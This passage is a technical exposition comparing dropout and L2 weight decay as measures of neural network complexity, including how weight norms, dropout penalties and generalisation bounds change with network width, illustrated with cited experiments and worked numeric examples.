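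The dropout penalty can also be small when the weights are large. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. A weight of 1,000 on that pixel adds a million to the squared norm and nothing to the dropout penalty. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that for any number C, there is a distribution of inputs of length 1 and a single-unit network with a dropout penalty of at most 1 and a weight norm above C. Small weights can't produce a large dropout penalty when the inputs are bounded, because they keep the activations small.

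Inputs that vary equally in all directions and are symmetric around zero make the comparison with L2 clean. A ReLU unit is then active half the time, and mean(aᵢ²) equals ½‖uᵢ‖². Writing qᵢ for the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, the two penalties are

L2, after the best rescaling: λ · Σ qᵢ

dropout: p/(1 − p) · ½ Σ qᵢ²

A network that puts all its weight in one unit, with q = 4, has a sum of 4 and a sum of squares of 16. Spreading the same total over four units with q = 1 keeps the sum at 4 but reduces the sum of squares to 4. L2 penalizes both networks equally, while dropout penalizes the spread-out one less. This formalizes the old explanation that dropout prevents "co-adaptation", where a few units come to depend on one another and dominate the output.

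### Why the penalty falls as a network widens

The width effect is clearest in a network without the ReLU, where W = VU and the lowest L2 penalty is λ times the trace norm of W (also called the nuclear norm), whatever the width.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the corresponding cost for dropout. They assumed the squared loss and isotropic inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and all of the same size. The penalty is p/(1 − p) · Σqᵢ², without the factor of ½ because no ReLU switches the units off. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so with h units

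Σ qᵢ² ≥ (Σ qᵢ)²/h ≥ ‖W‖*²/h

where ‖W‖* is the trace norm. They then proved that the lower limit is always reachable, because some pair of matrices U and V computes any given W with every qᵢ equal. At its optimum, then, dropout costs

p/(1 − p) · ‖W‖*² / h

For a W with trace norm 4, with p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the L2 penalty is 4 at both width 4 and width 400. The dropout penalty falls from 16/4 = 4 at width 4 to 16/400 = 0.04 at width 400, although the function is the same at both widths.

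To see how this changes the learned function, suppose the true relationship between inputs and outputs is a matrix with singular values 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and training minimises the penalised average loss exactly.

| Penalty | Width | Singular values learned |
|---|---|---|
| L2, λ = 1 | any | 1.50, 0.50, 0.10, 0 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 4 | 1.49, 0.49, 0.09, 0 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 400 | 1.99, 0.99, 0.59, 0.39 |

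At width 4, dropout has almost exactly the same effect as the L2 penalty, including removing the weakest direction entirely, but at width 400 it has almost no effect. Restoring a penalty of 4 at width 400 would require raising the dropout rate p to about 0.99, which would leave roughly four units active at each step.

Training seems to find these solutions. Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks of widths 20 and 80 with dropout and found that the loss converged to the predicted optimum and the products qᵢ quickly became equal.

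Arora and colleagues tested dropout on real data in a setting where the theory nearly applies. They predicted film ratings from the MovieLens dataset (10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users) by factoring the table of ratings into two matrices, which amounts to a two-layer linear network. They tried dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at five widths and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table below shows root-mean-square errors on unseen ratings. Its last column is the strength of the penalty on the squared trace norm, which equals p/(1 − p) divided by the width.

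| Width | Error without dropout | Best rate p | Error at that rate | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8041 | 0.1 | 0.7805 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.8315 | 0.3 | 0.7763 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.8431 | 0.3 | 0.7742 | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.8472 | 0.4 | 0.7722 | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.8473 | 0.4 | 0.7720 | 0.0035 |

The best dropout rate quadrupled as the network got wider, but the strength of the penalty stayed within a factor of two, so wider networks needed a higher rate to get about the same regularisation. The grid of rates was coarse, and the best rate was at its edge for three of the five widths, so the true optimum could be somewhat different. Still, the match is about as good as one could hope for from a formula with no free parameters. Error rose with width without dropout, but fell with width when the rate was tuned.

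### Where the 1/width result stops holding

The exact formula holds only for a linear network with squared loss and isotropic inputs. If the inputs are not isotropic, the formula needs only a small change. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, show that the trace norm then applies to W multiplied by the square root of the inputs' second-moment matrix. The penalty is therefore small in directions where the data barely vary, as in the linear model.

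They also extended the result to deep linear networks. With k hidden layers of equal width h, their factor in front of the squared trace norm works out to

(1 + p/((1 − p)h))ᵏ − 1

At p = 0.5 and width 4, the penalty's coefficient is 0.25 for one hidden layer and 0.95 for three. At width 400 and three layers it is 0.0075. The penalty therefore grows with depth but shrinks much faster with width. For deep networks the formula gives a lower bound on the penalty. The penalty reaches that bound only if the network can spread it equally among all its units, which Mianjy and Arora could guarantee only in some cases.

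When a network has a single output, the penalty doesn't favour low-rank solutions, because the trace norm of a one-row matrix, adjusted for the data, is just the typical size of the network's output. Dropout on the hidden layers therefore scales all the predictions down by one common factor. Arora and colleagues conclude that this kind of regularisation isn't meaningfully useful. Dropout can favour low-rank solutions only when the network has several outputs or a structure like the ratings table.

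For ReLU networks there is no equally exact formula, but width still appears in a bound. Arora and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity of two-layer ReLU networks with width h, one output and a dropout penalty of at most r. This complexity measures how well the family of networks can fit random labels of +1 and −1. The bound grows like √(hr), provided the ReLU doesn't remove nearly all of the signal in some direction of the data. A lower bound matches it up to a factor that depends on the data, so the complexity does grow with h. The same dropout penalty therefore allows a richer set of functions in a wider network. To compare the complexity of networks of different sizes, one would have to multiply the penalty by the width.

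Their experiment on MNIST digits 4 and 7 is consistent with this. They trained two-layer networks of various widths at dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Every network fitted the training set perfectly, and a higher dropout rate gave a smaller generalisation gap at every width. But at a fixed rate, dropout had less effect on co-adaptation as the networks widened. The generalisation gap also grew with width, whereas wider networks had lower test error in the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues.

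### Deep ReLU networks

The results so far assume that the noisy output equals, on average, the output without dropout. This fails when dropout is applied before a ReLU, because the ReLU responds differently to positive and negative noise. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) studies this case with the squared loss and dropout on both inputs and hidden units, and finds that the penalty no longer behaves like an ordinary regulariser.

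Their smallest example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and weights that all equal 1. On the input (1, −1), both hidden units receive 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. If the right answer is 8, the squared error is 64. Now apply dropout with p = 0.5. The output is nonzero only if the −1 disappears and the 1 survives, which happens a quarter of the time. Each hidden unit then computes 2, and dropout either doubles that to 4 or removes it. The output is 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16, and 0 otherwise, so the average squared error is

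(1/16)·0 + (2/16)·16 + (13/16)·64 = 54

Dropout has lowered the loss by 10, so the penalty is negative. The noise raised the average output from 0 to 1, which is closer to the label of 8. If the label were 0 instead, the same network on the same input would have a loss of 0 without dropout and 6 with it, so the penalty would be +6. The dropout penalty therefore depends on the label here, whereas an L2 penalty never does, and neither does the dropout penalty in linear or logistic regression. Helmbold and Long also prove that a negative penalty requires a negative weight, input or bias somewhere in the network.

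The dropout penalty can be negative, and it changes when the data are relabeled, so it can't be a measure of the function alone. This is a serious problem for using it to track complexity.

However, Helmbold and Long found two properties of dropout that look better than those of weight decay. First, the dropout penalty does not change under rescaling between whole layers, as well as around single units. Multiplying one layer's weights by c, dividing another's by c and adjusting the biases to match changes neither the function nor the penalty. Second, the growth of the dropout penalty when the weights are scaled up depends on the network's depth. In a network with four layers of weights, no biases and only positive weights and inputs, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 16 and the dropout penalty by 256, the square of 16, but multiplies the L2 penalty by only 4. Helmbold and Long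 suggest that dropout may therefore reflect the richness of a deep network's behaviour better than L2 does.

One of their formulas shows the width effect again, and its limits. Take a network with K inputs all equal to 1, layers of n hidden units, d layers of weights, and all weights equal. If the output is y, dropout at p = 0.5 adds

y² · [(1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/n)^(d−1) − 1]

With 16 inputs, 16 units per layer and three layers of weights, the bracket is 0.20. With 1,600 units per layer it is 0.064, almost all of it from the 1/K term. As the network widens, the penalty from dropping hidden units disappears and only the penalty from dropping inputs remains, because the number of inputs stays the same.

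Helmbold and Long also show that dropout can make a simple function's weights more elaborate. The task is to output 1 when all the inputs are 1 and 0 when they are all 0. Positive weights are enough for this, but for more than 18 inputs and a wide enough network, every optimal solution under dropout has at least one negative weight. Negative weights allow a block of hidden units in which unit i fires only if input i survives and all the earlier inputs are missing. Exactly one unit in the block fires no matter which inputs survive, so the block cancels out noise that won't be there at test time. The tendency also appears in practice, though not overwhelmingly. In 1,000 training runs with five inputs, the network trained with dropout ended with more negative weights than the same network trained without it 584 times and with fewer 338 times. Arora and colleagues dispute that this counts as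 co-adaptation, but they use a different definition, based on how evenly units contribute to the output.

### Experiments that set dropout beside L2

If dropout and L2 penalise different things, networks trained with them should learn different functions. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, looked for this difference in the interactions the networks learn. An interaction of order k is the part of a function that depends jointly on k inputs and can't be explained by any smaller group of them. If input dropout removes each input with probability p, an interaction of order k stays intact only when all k inputs are kept, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, that is 50% for a single input and 12.5% for three.

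Under their theorem, the average contribution of such an interaction shrinks by this factor, but the theorem treats dropout without the usual rescaling by 1/(1 − p). With the rescaling, the average of a product of k inputs doesn't shrink. Its variance rises instead, and for the squared loss this adds a penalty of (1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1 times the square of the product. At p = 0.5 that multiplier is 1 for one input, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four, so dropout still penalizes high-order interactions most.

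To test this, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 1,500 examples of pure noise, with 25 random inputs and a random target, so that anything the networks learned was spurious. To measure the interactions, they fitted decision trees of increasing depth, starting at 1, to each network's outputs and recorded how much each extra level explained. With 32 units per layer, input dropout and hidden-unit dropout both reduced the total amount learned, and both reduced high-order interactions the most. With 128 units per layer, hidden-unit dropout had little effect, while input dropout worked as well as before. This is what the formula with K and n predicts.

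On the same data, L2 affected interactions much less than dropout did. Weak penalties had little effect, a strong one had a modest effect, and above a coefficient of 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. Helmbold and Long had proved something similar for two-layer networks. In their example, once λ passes a threshold set by the size of the input, the best penalised solution has every weight at zero. This happens because the L2 penalty on a two-layer network grows in proportion to the absolute value of the output, so a small output can add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Ridge regression does not set every weight to zero at any finite λ, and neither does dropout in the linear case, where it only multiplies the slope by 1 − p.

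Whether having fewer interactions helps depends on the task. On New York bike-sharing data, where interactions between hour, day and week are real, Lengerich and colleagues found that the best dropout rate was 0. They also added an artificial class to a text-classification dataset that the network could recognise only by combining k extra features, and reported that the best rate fell from 0.375 to 0.125 as k went from 1 to 3. I'd put less weight on the second result, because accuracy for k = 3 was 0.41 at dropout rates of 0.125 and 0.25 and 0.40 at 0.375, with a spread of 0.01 to 0.02 between runs.

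Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2019) compared weight norms in *Effect of Various Regularizers on Model Complexities of Neural Networks*. They trained networks with seven options, including no regulariser, L2 and dropout, while adding increasing amounts of noise to the training inputs. They used a small convolutional network on four datasets and a much larger one, Wide ResNet 28-10, on CIFAR-10. L2 gave the smallest weight norm in both settings. On the large network, the norm was orders of magnitude smaller with L2 than with the other regularisers, although the accuracies were comparable. Dropout alone did not keep the norm down.

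Sharma and colleagues measure complexity by the weight norm and conclude that L2 leads to simpler models. But L2 penalises the weight norm, so it is bound to do well on this measure. Both networks also had batch normalisation on every layer, which makes the norm of the weights feeding into it almost meaningless. If anything, the result is evidence against the norm as a measure of complexity, since networks with similar accuracy had very different norms.

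Test accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, trained two networks on 3,000 blurred MNIST digits, some with randomised labels. One was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the other was a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 300 units. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, with the peak during training in parentheses.

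| Network | Random labels | No regulariser | Dropout | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 89.6 (90.2) | 95.8 (95.9) | 83.1 (87.1) |
| | 30% | 62.0 (85.2) | 80.9 (92.0) | 72.2 (79.2) |
| | 60% | 37.3 (73.7) | 59.2 (83.7) | 10.0 (62.3) |
| Fully connected | 0% | 82.1 (82.3) | 79.5 (80.0) | 72.8 (79.6) |
| | 30% | 59.5 (75.3) | 73.7 (75.5) | 58.7 (74.6) |
| | 60% | 36.9 (65.6) | 55.6 (57.1) | 10.0 (63.1) |

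Dropout beats the L2 penalty at the end of training in every row, but the comparison is unfair to L2. Szolnoky and colleagues tuned each regulariser once, on 6,000 images with half the labels random, over 100 passes through the data. They then kept the tuned values for runs of 400 passes. By the end of the runs with 60% random labels, the L2 penalty had reduced the network to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten digits. The fully connected network ended at chance even with the data size and label noise used for tuning. This is probably because the penalty had four times as long to act, which fits the finding that its effect builds up over about 1/(ηλ) steps.

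The peak accuracies were closer together. For the fully connected network with 60% random labels, accuracy peaked at 63.1% with the L2 penalty, 57.1% with dropout and 65.6% with no regulariser, so stopping the unregularised network early would have beaten both. Dropout didn't prevent memorisation. With dropout, LeNet-5's accuracy on 30% random labels fell from 92.0% to 80.9% by the end of training, a large drop, though smaller than without dropout.

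### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Dropout became famous through image classification. Helmbold and Long recall that Geoffrey Hinton credited it with much of his group's success in the 2012 ImageNet competition. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues against using it in language models trained on each text only once.

That advice is unsurprising given the penalty formulas. Dropout helps by reducing the generalisation gap, which is already close to zero in this setting. The layers are also thousands of units wide, so a standard dropout rate adds only a weak penalty, while the noise still slows learning.

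Weight decay is still standard there, probably because it affects the size of the training steps. Dropout can't easily have that effect, because its penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

On repeated text, strong weight decay helped considerably. Dropout might help too, but the 1/width result suggests that a rate tuned on a small model would be too weak for a larger one. A fair comparison would retune the dropout rate at every width, as the MovieLens experiment did, and tune weight decay just as carefully.

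| | L2 penalty | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| What it charges for | The sum of squared weights; in a two-layer ReLU network, after the best rescaling, λ Σ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ | The extra loss from noise; for the squared loss and one hidden layer, p/(1 − p) · Σ‖vᵢ‖² · mean(aᵢ²) |
| Dependence on data | None | Depends on the activations, and in deeper ReLU networks on the labels too |
| Response to rescaling | Changes, and is lowest when a unit's incoming and outgoing norms are equal | None |
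| Response to width, for a fixed linear function at its cheapest | None: λ‖W‖* | Falls as 1/h: p/(1 − p) · ‖W‖*²/h |

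## Why measured weight norms grow with width

The fullest measurements of how weight norms change with width come from a 2018 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues, who trained the two-layer network f(x) = V[Ux]₊ on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used 13 widths, doubling from 8 to 32,768 hidden units. They trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in batches of 64 images, and used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. Each run stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, or after 1,000 passes through the data.

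On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error, but test error kept falling as networks grew well beyond that width. Wider networks also reached the stopping loss in fewer passes. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 11 widths behaved the same way.

In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, the norm of the output layer V fell slightly as width increased, while the norm of the hidden layer U fell at first and then rose. The hidden layer's spectral norm (its largest singular value) followed the same pattern but rose more slowly. The hidden layer's distance from its random starting weights U₀, ‖U − U₀‖, kept falling. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the hidden layer's norm grows because the starting weights of a wider network have a larger norm.

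### The norm before training starts

Training starts from small random weights, because hidden units that start out identical would stay identical. A common rule for ReLU networks gives each hidden weight a variance of 2/d, where d is the number of inputs. This keeps signals the same size from layer to layer. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the weighted sum entering each unit has a mean square of 2, and the ReLU halves that by setting negative sums to zero.

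The hidden layer has h × d weights, so its expected squared norm is

h × d × 2/d = 2h

The hidden layer's norm is therefore about 11 at 64 units and 91 at 4,096 before any training. The same rule gives the output weights a variance of 2/h, so their squared norm is c × h × 2/h = 2c, which is 20 for ten classes at any width. This fits the finding that only the hidden layer's norm grew.

Training then moves the weights. In a space with this many dimensions the movement tends to be roughly perpendicular to the starting weights, and if it is, Pythagoras gives

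‖U‖² ≈ 2h + ‖U − U₀‖²

The distances in the next table are invented, but they fall with width as the measured ones did.

| Width | Starting norm | Distance moved | Final norm | Angle each unit turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 82° |
| 64 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 61° |
| 512 | 32 | 14 | 35 | 24° |
| 4,096 | 91 | 10 | 91 | 6° |

As width grows, the final norm falls and then rises, while the distance from the starting weights only falls. The angles also agree with the 2018 measurements, in which hidden units ended training almost perpendicular to their starting weights in narrow networks and almost aligned with them in wide ones. At 4,096 units, almost all of the trained layer's norm comes from its random initialization.

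Neyshabur and colleagues explain the shrinking distance with a limiting case. An infinitely wide random hidden layer contains every possible feature, so training only has to pick the useful ones by setting the output weights. Wider finite networks come closer to this limit, so their hidden weights need to move less.

How fast the starting norm grows depends on the rule for drawing the weights. For MNIST, with 784 inputs, three rules give these values for the hidden layer of a two-layer network:

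| Variance of each weight | Expected squared norm | Norm at 64 units | Norm at 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/d | 2h | 11 | 91 |
| 2/(d + h) | 2dh/(d + h) | 11 | 36 |
| 1/h | d | 28 | 28 |

With a variance of 1/h, the starting norm is independent of width only in a layer connected directly to the inputs. A deeper network also has layers with h × h weights, where this variance gives a squared norm of h, so the norm still grows with width.

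### A network that has learned nothing

An untrained network shows why a norm measured from zero can mislead. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, proved that the generalisation gap of a randomly initialised network shrinks like 1/√m with m training examples, whatever its width. The random weights don't depend on the training set, so the error on the training examples is a fair estimate of the error on new data. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the gap is typically around a tenth of a percentage point.

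The usual norm-based bounds depend on the product of the squared norms of all the layers. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that in an untrained network with D layers of weights and width h, this product grows at least as fast as h^(D−2), ignoring logarithmic factors. With five layers that is h³, so widening the network from 40 to 5,120 units per layer multiplies the product by about two million, while the guarantee on the gap stays the same.

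An untrained classifier has high error on both training data and new data, but a complexity measure should not rate it as two million times more complex because it is wider. Description length avoids this problem because a program of a few lines can reproduce the untrained network at any width, using a random number generator and a short seed to produce the starting weights.

### Distance from initialisation

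Nagarajan and Kolter therefore proposed measuring how far the weights move from their initial values. They trained networks with four hidden layers on up to 32,768 MNIST images, at widths from 40 to 5,120, until at least 99% of the images had a margin of 10 or more. The distance from initialisation stayed flat or fell as the networks widened. In some of their other experiments, which included CIFAR-10, it rose slightly at very large widths. The distance also increased with the share of random labels in the training set.

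Distance from initialisation therefore passes the random-label test and roughly passes the width test, but it fails the rescaling test because rescaling a unit can move the weights far from their initial values without changing any output. Distance also depends on the starting weights, so two training runs can reach the same function from different starting points and travel different distances. It is better described as a measure of how far training moved the weights than of the function's complexity.

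Distance from initialisation also grows with the training set size m, roughly like m^0.25 to m^0.4 in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. More data normally shrinks the generalisation gap, so a larger distance cannot by itself mean worse generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a bound that uses distance and doesn't depend on width, but only for networks without ReLUs. For D layers of weights and distance r, the bound grows like (r + 1)^D / √m. With five layers and r growing like m^0.25, the numerator grows roughly like m^1.25, faster than √m, so the bound gets worse as the training set grows.

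They left open whether distance from initialisation is enough to explain generalisation. Most generalisation bounds of this kind rely on uniform convergence, which means that a single guarantee covers every function in some class. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, later constructed overparameterised examples in which any uniform convergence bound is vacuous, which is a reason for pessimism about this style of proof.

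### A bound that adds up hidden units

For two-layer ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues found a bound that does fall as width grows. Earlier bounds treated each layer as a single block, but this one is computed from individual hidden units. Each unit has a "unit capacity", which is how far its incoming weights moved from their starting values, ‖uᵢ − uᵢ⁰‖, and a "unit impact", which is the norm of its outgoing weights, ‖vᵢ‖. The bound mainly sums capacity times impact over the units, plus a contribution from the starting weights.

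In the width experiments, capacity and impact each shrank faster than 1/√h, so their product shrank faster than 1/h and its sum over the h units fell.

Written in terms of whole layers, with c classes, margin γ, inputs of typical length B, and constants and logarithmic factors left out, the bound is

error on new data ≤ margin error + √c · ‖V‖ · (‖U − U₀‖ + ‖U₀‖₂) · B / (γ√m) + √(h/m)

The starting weights still appear in the bound, but through their spectral norm ‖U₀‖₂. For a network of width 32,768 on CIFAR-10, which has d = 3,072 inputs, starting weights drawn with variance 2/d have a spectral norm of about 6 and a full norm of 256. This difference is why the bound can fall where bounds based on the full norm rise. Of all the bounds that Neyshabur and colleagues compared, theirs was the only one that kept falling up to their largest networks, which had about 100 million weights. When they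 divided each training example's margin by their measure, the results also separated networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones.

The last term, √(h/m), comes from the method of proof. The proof starts with fixed limits on each unit's capacity and impact. To cover whatever values training might produce, it must hold for many sets of limits at once, and the number of sets grows with the number of units. With 50,000 examples, the term is 0.04 at 64 units, 0.29 at 4,096 and 0.81 at 32,768. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so at the largest width this term alone would take up most of the range in which the bound is informative.

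In the experiments the main term was much larger than the extra term, so the total still fell. Neyshabur and colleagues suspect the extra term is an artefact of their proof. They also proved a version that nearly removes it by replacing the norms of V and U − U₀ with measures that give more weight to the largest units. If all the units are of similar size, these measures are about equal to the norms they replace. If one unit dominates, each measure can be up to about √h/e times the norm it replaces, which is about 24 times at 4,096 units.

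Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the main term can't be improved much, because for some datasets, networks with given unit capacities and impacts can fit random labels about as well as the upper bound allows. The upper bound is still far too large to guarantee anything about a real network. Generalisation bounds usually behave like √(C/m), where C is an effective capacity and m is the number of training examples, and here C was much larger than m. The bound is useful for its trend with width, and so far only for two-layer networks. It also doesn't explain why gradient descent produces the small distances it relies on.

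### Norms that grow with training time

Norms also depend on when training stops, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the weights up, as noted earlier.

With two classes, the cross-entropy on an example with margin z is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which reaches 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 and 0.001 at a margin of 6.9. In a two-layer network, multiplying every weight by a multiplies every margin by a². Lowering the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 by scaling alone therefore raises the squared norm by half without changing any prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01 for their two-layer networks and 0.001 for their ResNets, so their norms would not be comparable even if the architectures were.

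*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the norms of three deep architectures rose steadily during training on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, but not with it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay first grokked, meaning that their test accuracy improved suddenly long after they had fitted the training data, and then lost that accuracy much later. Their weight norm rose continuously throughout, so it did not indicate whether test accuracy would rise or fall. With a small amount of decay, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy stayed near its peak.

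Dividing by the margin removes the effect of overall scale. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues used a measure that for a two-layer network is proportional to

‖U‖² ‖V‖² / γ²

Multiplying all the weights by a multiplies the numerator and the denominator by a⁴, so the ratio doesn't change. A single odd image can distort the smallest margin in a training set, so γ is chosen to leave a small share of the examples below it, 5% in the plots.

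At a fixed width, margin-adjusted norms track test error well. In one experiment, VGG networks, which are deep image classifiers, were trained on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the correct images perfectly, but those that had memorised more random labels had higher test error and larger margin-adjusted norms. Because the networks all had the same architecture, the starting weights added about the same amount to each norm, and the differences came from training.

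Comparing networks of different widths is harder because their starting weights contribute different amounts to the norm, and dividing by the margin does not remove these contributions. This is probably why the margin-adjusted norm in the 2017 MNIST experiments began to rise again after 128 units. Stopping training at the same loss, as in the 2018 experiments, does not remove them either.

### The effect of output scaling

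Theoretical papers often multiply a network's output by a factor that depends on its width, so that the output stays a sensible size as the width grows. This factor changes the weight norm needed to represent a given function. Suppose h identical hidden units must together contribute 1 to the output.

| Factor on the output | Outgoing weight of each unit | Norm of all the outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
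| none | 1/h | 1/√h |
| 1/√h | 1/√h | 1 |
| 1/h | 1 | √h |

The norm of the output weights can fall, stay constant or rise with width for the same function, depending only on how the network is parameterized. A claim that norms grow with width therefore means little unless it specifies the parameterization.

The convention also changes the effect of an L2 penalty. With a factor of 1/√h, the sum of the products ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ has to be √h times as large to give the same output. At a fixed λ, the penalty for the same function therefore grows as √h, and is eight times as large at 4,096 units as at 64. As width increases, λ can exceed the threshold described earlier, above which the best solution sets every weight to zero.

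*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for this collapse in two-layer ReLU networks, based on the width, the output scaling and the strength of the penalty. In its experiments, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent collapsed as predicted, but those trained with Adam and AdamW did not. This agrees with the earlier point that weight decay under AdamW isn't a uniform L2 penalty.

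### Models whose norm falls with width

In random-feature models, the norm and the test error both fall as width grows. These models are two-layer networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so training sets only the output weights. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted such models with varying numbers of features to 10,000 MNIST images. When several solutions fitted the training data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

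Test error fell and then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit every training example. The error then fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the output weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined.

At the peak, essentially one solution fits the data, and it may need enormous weights. Extra features allow more solutions, and the smallest norm among them cannot rise as features are added. Belkin and colleagues argue that the smallest-norm solution is also the smoothest. For data without noise, they proved that the largest error of a function that fits the training data is at most proportional to the sum of its norm and the true function's norm. This is the norm of the function itself, which the random-feature model approaches as it widens.

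In a small example with 10 data points and random ReLU features, the norm of the output weights fell from about 110 at 40 features to about 2.5 at 4,000, a factor of 44. Multiplied by the square root of the width, the norm fell from about 695 to 159, roughly a factor of four.

These figures leave out the hidden weights. In Belkin and colleagues' ReLU models, each hidden unit's incoming weights have norm 1, so the hidden layer's norm is √h, about 6 at 40 units and 63 at 4,000. The full norm could therefore rise with width even as the norm of the output weights fell. Trained two-layer networks show a similar pattern, in which the hidden layer's norm grows with width and the output layer's norm shrinks slightly.

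Belkin and colleagues also trained both layers of two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images. Test error peaked at around 50 hidden units, where the number of weights roughly equals the number of images times the number of classes, and fell again in wider networks. They found the result compatible with the conjecture that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms, but this result does not show that the norms fell.

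### Equal norms and different errors

In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the exact relation between norm and error for linear and random-feature models. For smallest-norm solutions with more features than training examples, the error on new data is linear in the squared norm. The slope depends on the kind of data and the number of examples, but not on the width. As the model widens, its norm and error fall together along this line.

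The norm alone does not predict the error. Random-feature models can have the same norm on either side of the peak, and the wider one has the lower error. Changing the amount of data weakens the link between norm and error further. The table shows the error beyond the unavoidable noise, calculated from Wang and colleagues' formulas for linear regression. It assumes 500 uncorrelated inputs, true weights with a squared norm of 10, and noise with a variance of 1.

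| Training examples | Squared norm of the solution | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 6 |
| 400 | 12 | 6 |
| 750 | 12 | 2 |

The models fitted to 250 and 400 examples have the same error, although one has twice the squared norm of the other. The models fitted to 400 and 750 examples have the same norm, but one has three times the error.

With the best L2 penalty, the relation reverses, and a larger norm goes with a smaller excess error. In the same example, the best λ is 50, and the excess error is then 10 minus the squared norm, so it is 3 when the squared norm is 7 and 6 when the squared norm is 4. The norm here mostly measures how much of the true signal the model has recovered, because the penalty keeps the weights small until there is enough data to justify larger ones. A small norm can therefore come from a simple true function or from a shortage of data.

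Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of different widths on 4,000 MNIST images with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels randomised, repeating each run 10 times. The sum of squared weights kept rising with width, but more slowly once the network could fit its training set. Part of this slowdown may come from their use of Xavier initialisation, which in its usual form has a variance of 2/(d + h). With this variance, the starting norm levels off at large widths. Distance from initialisation rose with width until the network could fit its training set, then fell, and later rose slowly again.

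The path norm tracked test error best. For a two-layer network it is essentially

Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖²

As width increased, the path norm rose until the network could fit the data and then fell, and beyond that point test error fell almost linearly with it. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the path norm. However, like the dropout penalty, which reduces to the same sum under the symmetric inputs considered earlier, the path norm shrinks when a unit is split into identical copies that together compute the same function. The corresponding generalisation bound multiplies the path norm by the width to compensate. When Neyshabur and colleagues included that factor in 2017, the measure no longer explained why wider networks did better. Some of the path norm's apparent success may come from spreading the same function over more units.

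### Growth under weight decay

Weight norms therefore grow with width mainly in the hidden layers of networks that start from standard random weights and train without weight decay. Most of this growth comes from the starting weights. It is weak evidence that the L2 penalty fails to track complexity, because training without the penalty does not push the starting weights toward zero.

Weight decay gradually removes the starting weights. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, it multiplies their contribution by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and batches of 128 images, 200 passes over CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 steps and leave about 2% of that contribution. At 4,096 units, its norm would fall from 91 to below 2. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, the same number of steps removes less than 1%, so the network's weight norm would still grow with width.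 Cutting the learning rate during training, as most image classifiers do, also leaves more of the starting weights in place. For a plain ReLU network, enough decay should bring the norm close to the minimal norm, which cannot rise with width for a given function.

Recent width comparisons with weight decay are few and cover narrow ranges. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes ReLU networks trained on MNIST with λ = 0.0001 at four widths spanning a factor of eight. Neural collapse is a late stage of training in which the last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for every example of a class. The wider networks reached it sooner (after 257 passes through the data at the largest width and 383 at the smallest), but the size of the last layer's outputs at that point hardly changed with width. These outputs are activations, so the result is not direct evidence about the weights.

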